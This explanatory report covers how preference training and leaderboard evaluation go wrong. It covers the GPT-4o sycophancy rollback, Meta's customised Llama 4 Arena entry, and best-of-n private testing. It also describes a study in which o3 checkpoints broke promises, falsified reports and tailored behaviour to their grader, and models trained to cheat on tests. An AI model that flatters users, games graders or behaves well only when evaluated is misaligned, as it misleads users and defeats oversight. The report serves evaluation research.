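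## What happened in deployed systems and laboratory training runs

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Four days later, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The new version had done well in most of OpenAI's own tests.

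### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes to the model's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

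OpenAI then tested the combined model. The results generally looked good in offline evaluations, which use stored prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Users also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no pre-launch test measured it.

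The company had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a weaker check than it looked because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which training had just taught the model to earn. Even if different users took part in the trial, they applied the same criterion. Good ratings could confirm that the model had learned what users approve of, but users may approve of answers that don't benefit them, as Cheng and colleagues' participants did.

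OpenAI monitored the update for two days after the rollout and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. OpenAI says it relied on early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, but does not say which of these revealed the problem.

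After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the A/B results look good. It planned an extra trial with volunteers for some launches. OpenAI made these promises within days of the incident and gave no evidence at the time that the new process would have stopped the update.

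### What OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI's account of what it tested and why it launched is first-hand, but its explanation of why the model became sycophantic is an inference. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from earlier the same week, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The longer post is more cautious, offering an "early assessment" that several changes may have combined to cause the problem. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

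Changes that look harmless one at a time could do this together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 0.3 points higher in combined reward than a flattering one, and each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.12. After any one change, the candid answer still leads by 0.18. After all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.06. If the KL penalty is weak, even that small lead can be enough for the model to learn to give the flattering answer most of the time.

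To find out how much the thumbs ratings contributed, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without them and keep everything else the same. Neither of its posts includes this comparison, reward curves, or a measure of sycophancy before and after the update. We therefore can't tell whether this was over-optimisation or accurate optimisation of a signal that rewards agreement. The favourable A/B test points towards the second explanation, but OpenAI has not published its size.

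The case also provides little evidence of how often preference training goes wrong. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and outsiders have a detailed account of this one because the fault was obvious within days. A subtler fault that users enjoyed might never lead to a rollback or a public explanation.

### Tuning a model for public votes

Unlike thumbs ratings, which are a company's private data, votes on Chatbot Arena decide a public ranking, so developers have a reason to optimise for them directly. Meta did so with a version of Llama 4 Maverick, a model it released for anyone to download in April 2025. Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" in the launch announcement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog. According to a report by The Verge in the AI Incident Database, Meta said in the fine print that it had optimised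 this version "for conversationality". The public version was different, and The Decoder (2025) reported that it ranked only 32nd.

LMArena, which ran the site, released more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version of Llama 4. The model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name.

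The drop to 32nd place doesn't show that voters were wrong to prefer the experimental version, since some may have enjoyed a chattier model. Length and formatting are known to sway voters and probably helped, but the two versions may have differed in other ways, so the drop can't be attributed to style alone. The clearest problem was the label, because a developer who chose Maverick for its score of 1417 would have downloaded a different version from the one that received that score.

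### Choosing the best of many private tests

Companies can also raise their Arena scores by privately testing many versions of a model and releasing the one that scores highest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before the release of Llama 4 and that Google had tested ten between January and March 2025. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 versions then released one publicly, and it ranked second.

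This is best-of-*n* applied to models instead of answers, and the winner's score is inflated for the same reason. If *n* versions are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of $\sigma$, the highest score is too high on average by

$$\sigma\,m_n,$$

where $m_n$ is the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

The size of the effect is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of models and report two different gains in the same paper, about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 points from twenty. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that these gains depend on a spread that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. The formula supports the objection, since the first gain requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

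LMArena itself estimates the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would turn a 50% win rate into 51.6%. This is plausible, since with 3,000 votes between evenly matched models the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of fifty identical models would score about 14 points too high. But LMArena's estimate covers only luck, whereas the versions in Singh and colleagues' simulation also differ in how much voters really like them.

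Singh and colleagues then submitted two identical copies of their model Aya-Vision-8B to the Arena. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be chance. It must have been chance, because the copies were identical, but a company that published only the higher score would still have benefited from it. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097. That difference is a little over twice its standard error, so some of it was probably real.

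Collecting new votes after the choice removes the luck, but not any advantage from suiting voters' tastes, which new voters will tend to share. LMArena thinks this advantage is legitimate and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues call the advantage overfitting to the Arena. When they raised the share of Arena data in fine-tuning from zero to 70%, the win rate against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a benchmark based on Arena prompts. The same data gave limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show how much human votes would have changed.

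The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues say only a few favoured companies knew they could test many versions. LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to everyone. Both have an interest in the outcome. LMArena was defending its product, and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after submitting a model of their own.

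### What the new rules changed

By September 2025, LMArena had a rule to guard against scores that were high by chance. If it collected votes on a model before release, it would mark the score as preliminary until enough people had voted on the public version. The policy sets no minimum number of votes, although LMArena had mentioned 2,000 new votes in its reply to Singh and colleagues.

The site is now called Arena, and its policy of April 2026 also covers the mismatch that occurred with Maverick. A company may list a model shortly before its public release only if it confirms in writing that the listed and public versions will be identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until voters have tested the public version.

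Companies can still test several anonymous versions, see the results privately and withdraw any versions they don't like. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, such as three versions at a time, and for the publication of every score, but the policy requires neither. Arena also shares conversation data from these tests with the companies to help them improve their models. The new rules make a published score more likely to describe the public model, but companies can still optimise that model for the voters.

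### Acting on beliefs about the grader

A model that recognises what is evaluating it could adapt its answers to suit it, without anyone choosing between versions. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, looked for this tendency in four checkpoints from the training of OpenAI's o3 model. This was capability training, intended to make the model better at tasks, not preference training, and the checkpoints had received no safety training. The results therefore do not show what RLHF does to a model.

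Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, since a model can learn to skip difficult tests without representing a grader. A reward-seeking model can also behave well if it believes that the grader rewards good behaviour.

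Asking a model directly or describing a grader in the prompt gives unreliable results. In one transcript, the model reasoned that it should side with users because the graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the checkpoints' beliefs through further training. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, that describe what a grader rewards but never show a model acting on it.

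Changing only the belief about the grader would be ambiguous. A model that learned that the grader likes double quotation marks in code might start using them because it assumed that users like them too. So each set of documents gave an opposite preference to someone else, such as OpenAI's leadership. One copy of the checkpoint learned that the grader wants double quotation marks and the leadership wants single ones, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

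$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{other wants not-}f) - R(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ \text{other wants } f),$$

where $R$ is how often the model's code has feature $f$. A positive gap means that the grader's preference had more influence. For most comparisons, Højmark and colleagues convert each rate to log-odds first, so that rates near 0% or 100% can still register a change.

Averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three features of coding style, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gaps in pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. The gap in the grader's favour clearly grew on two of the four main evaluations, but results were mixed on the other two.

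The researchers repeated the test with honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise in about 300 attempts per case.

| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Believes grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Ratio of the odds |
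|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint had already broken promises at close to the 87% rate before it saw the documents, so they did not teach it to do so. The large change came from the opposite belief, which made it keep its promise in 91% of cases even though it had also learned that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. The late checkpoint showed a similarly large gap in a second test, in which it could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report.

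Højmark and colleagues examined other explanations for the rise and found none that accounted for it. One was that later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better, which would enlarge an existing lean towards the grader but leave gaps near zero unchanged. The researchers also tried their method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four evaluations it slightly favoured the grader for a model trained to please users, perhaps because that training had been weak. The trend between checkpoints is therefore more trustworthy than the size of any single gap, but it comes from one training run and mostly from short coding tasks.

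A separate test used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one coding-style feature, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original. Training that rewards cheating can make a model more responsive to any grader's apparent preferences, though the size of the effect differed greatly between these two models.

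These results matter for preference evaluations because a policy may still recognise a held-out evaluator. It might identify a benchmark from the style of the prompts and write whatever it believes the judge prefers. The win rate would then describe its behaviour under evaluation, and ordinary users might get different answers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues make this argument about alignment tests in their blog post on the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026): a good score would no longer distinguish well-behaved models from those that behave well only for the grader. The study did not test a preference-trained model or measure a win rate, so the size of the problem for preference evaluations is unknown.

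Checking whether a model has recognised an evaluation is also hard. In an earlier post, OpenAI researchers say that by the end of capability training, the model's reasoning about oversight was sometimes so elaborate that they couldn't tell whether the model believed it was being evaluated.

When a model exploits an evaluation, the score can depend mainly on how the evaluator counts the exploits. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It estimated the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. This measures task success rather than human preference. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, 71 hours when cheating attempts were discarded, and over 270 hours when they counted as success. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.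 OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report before publication. METR says their review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could have blocked any that relied on confidential information.
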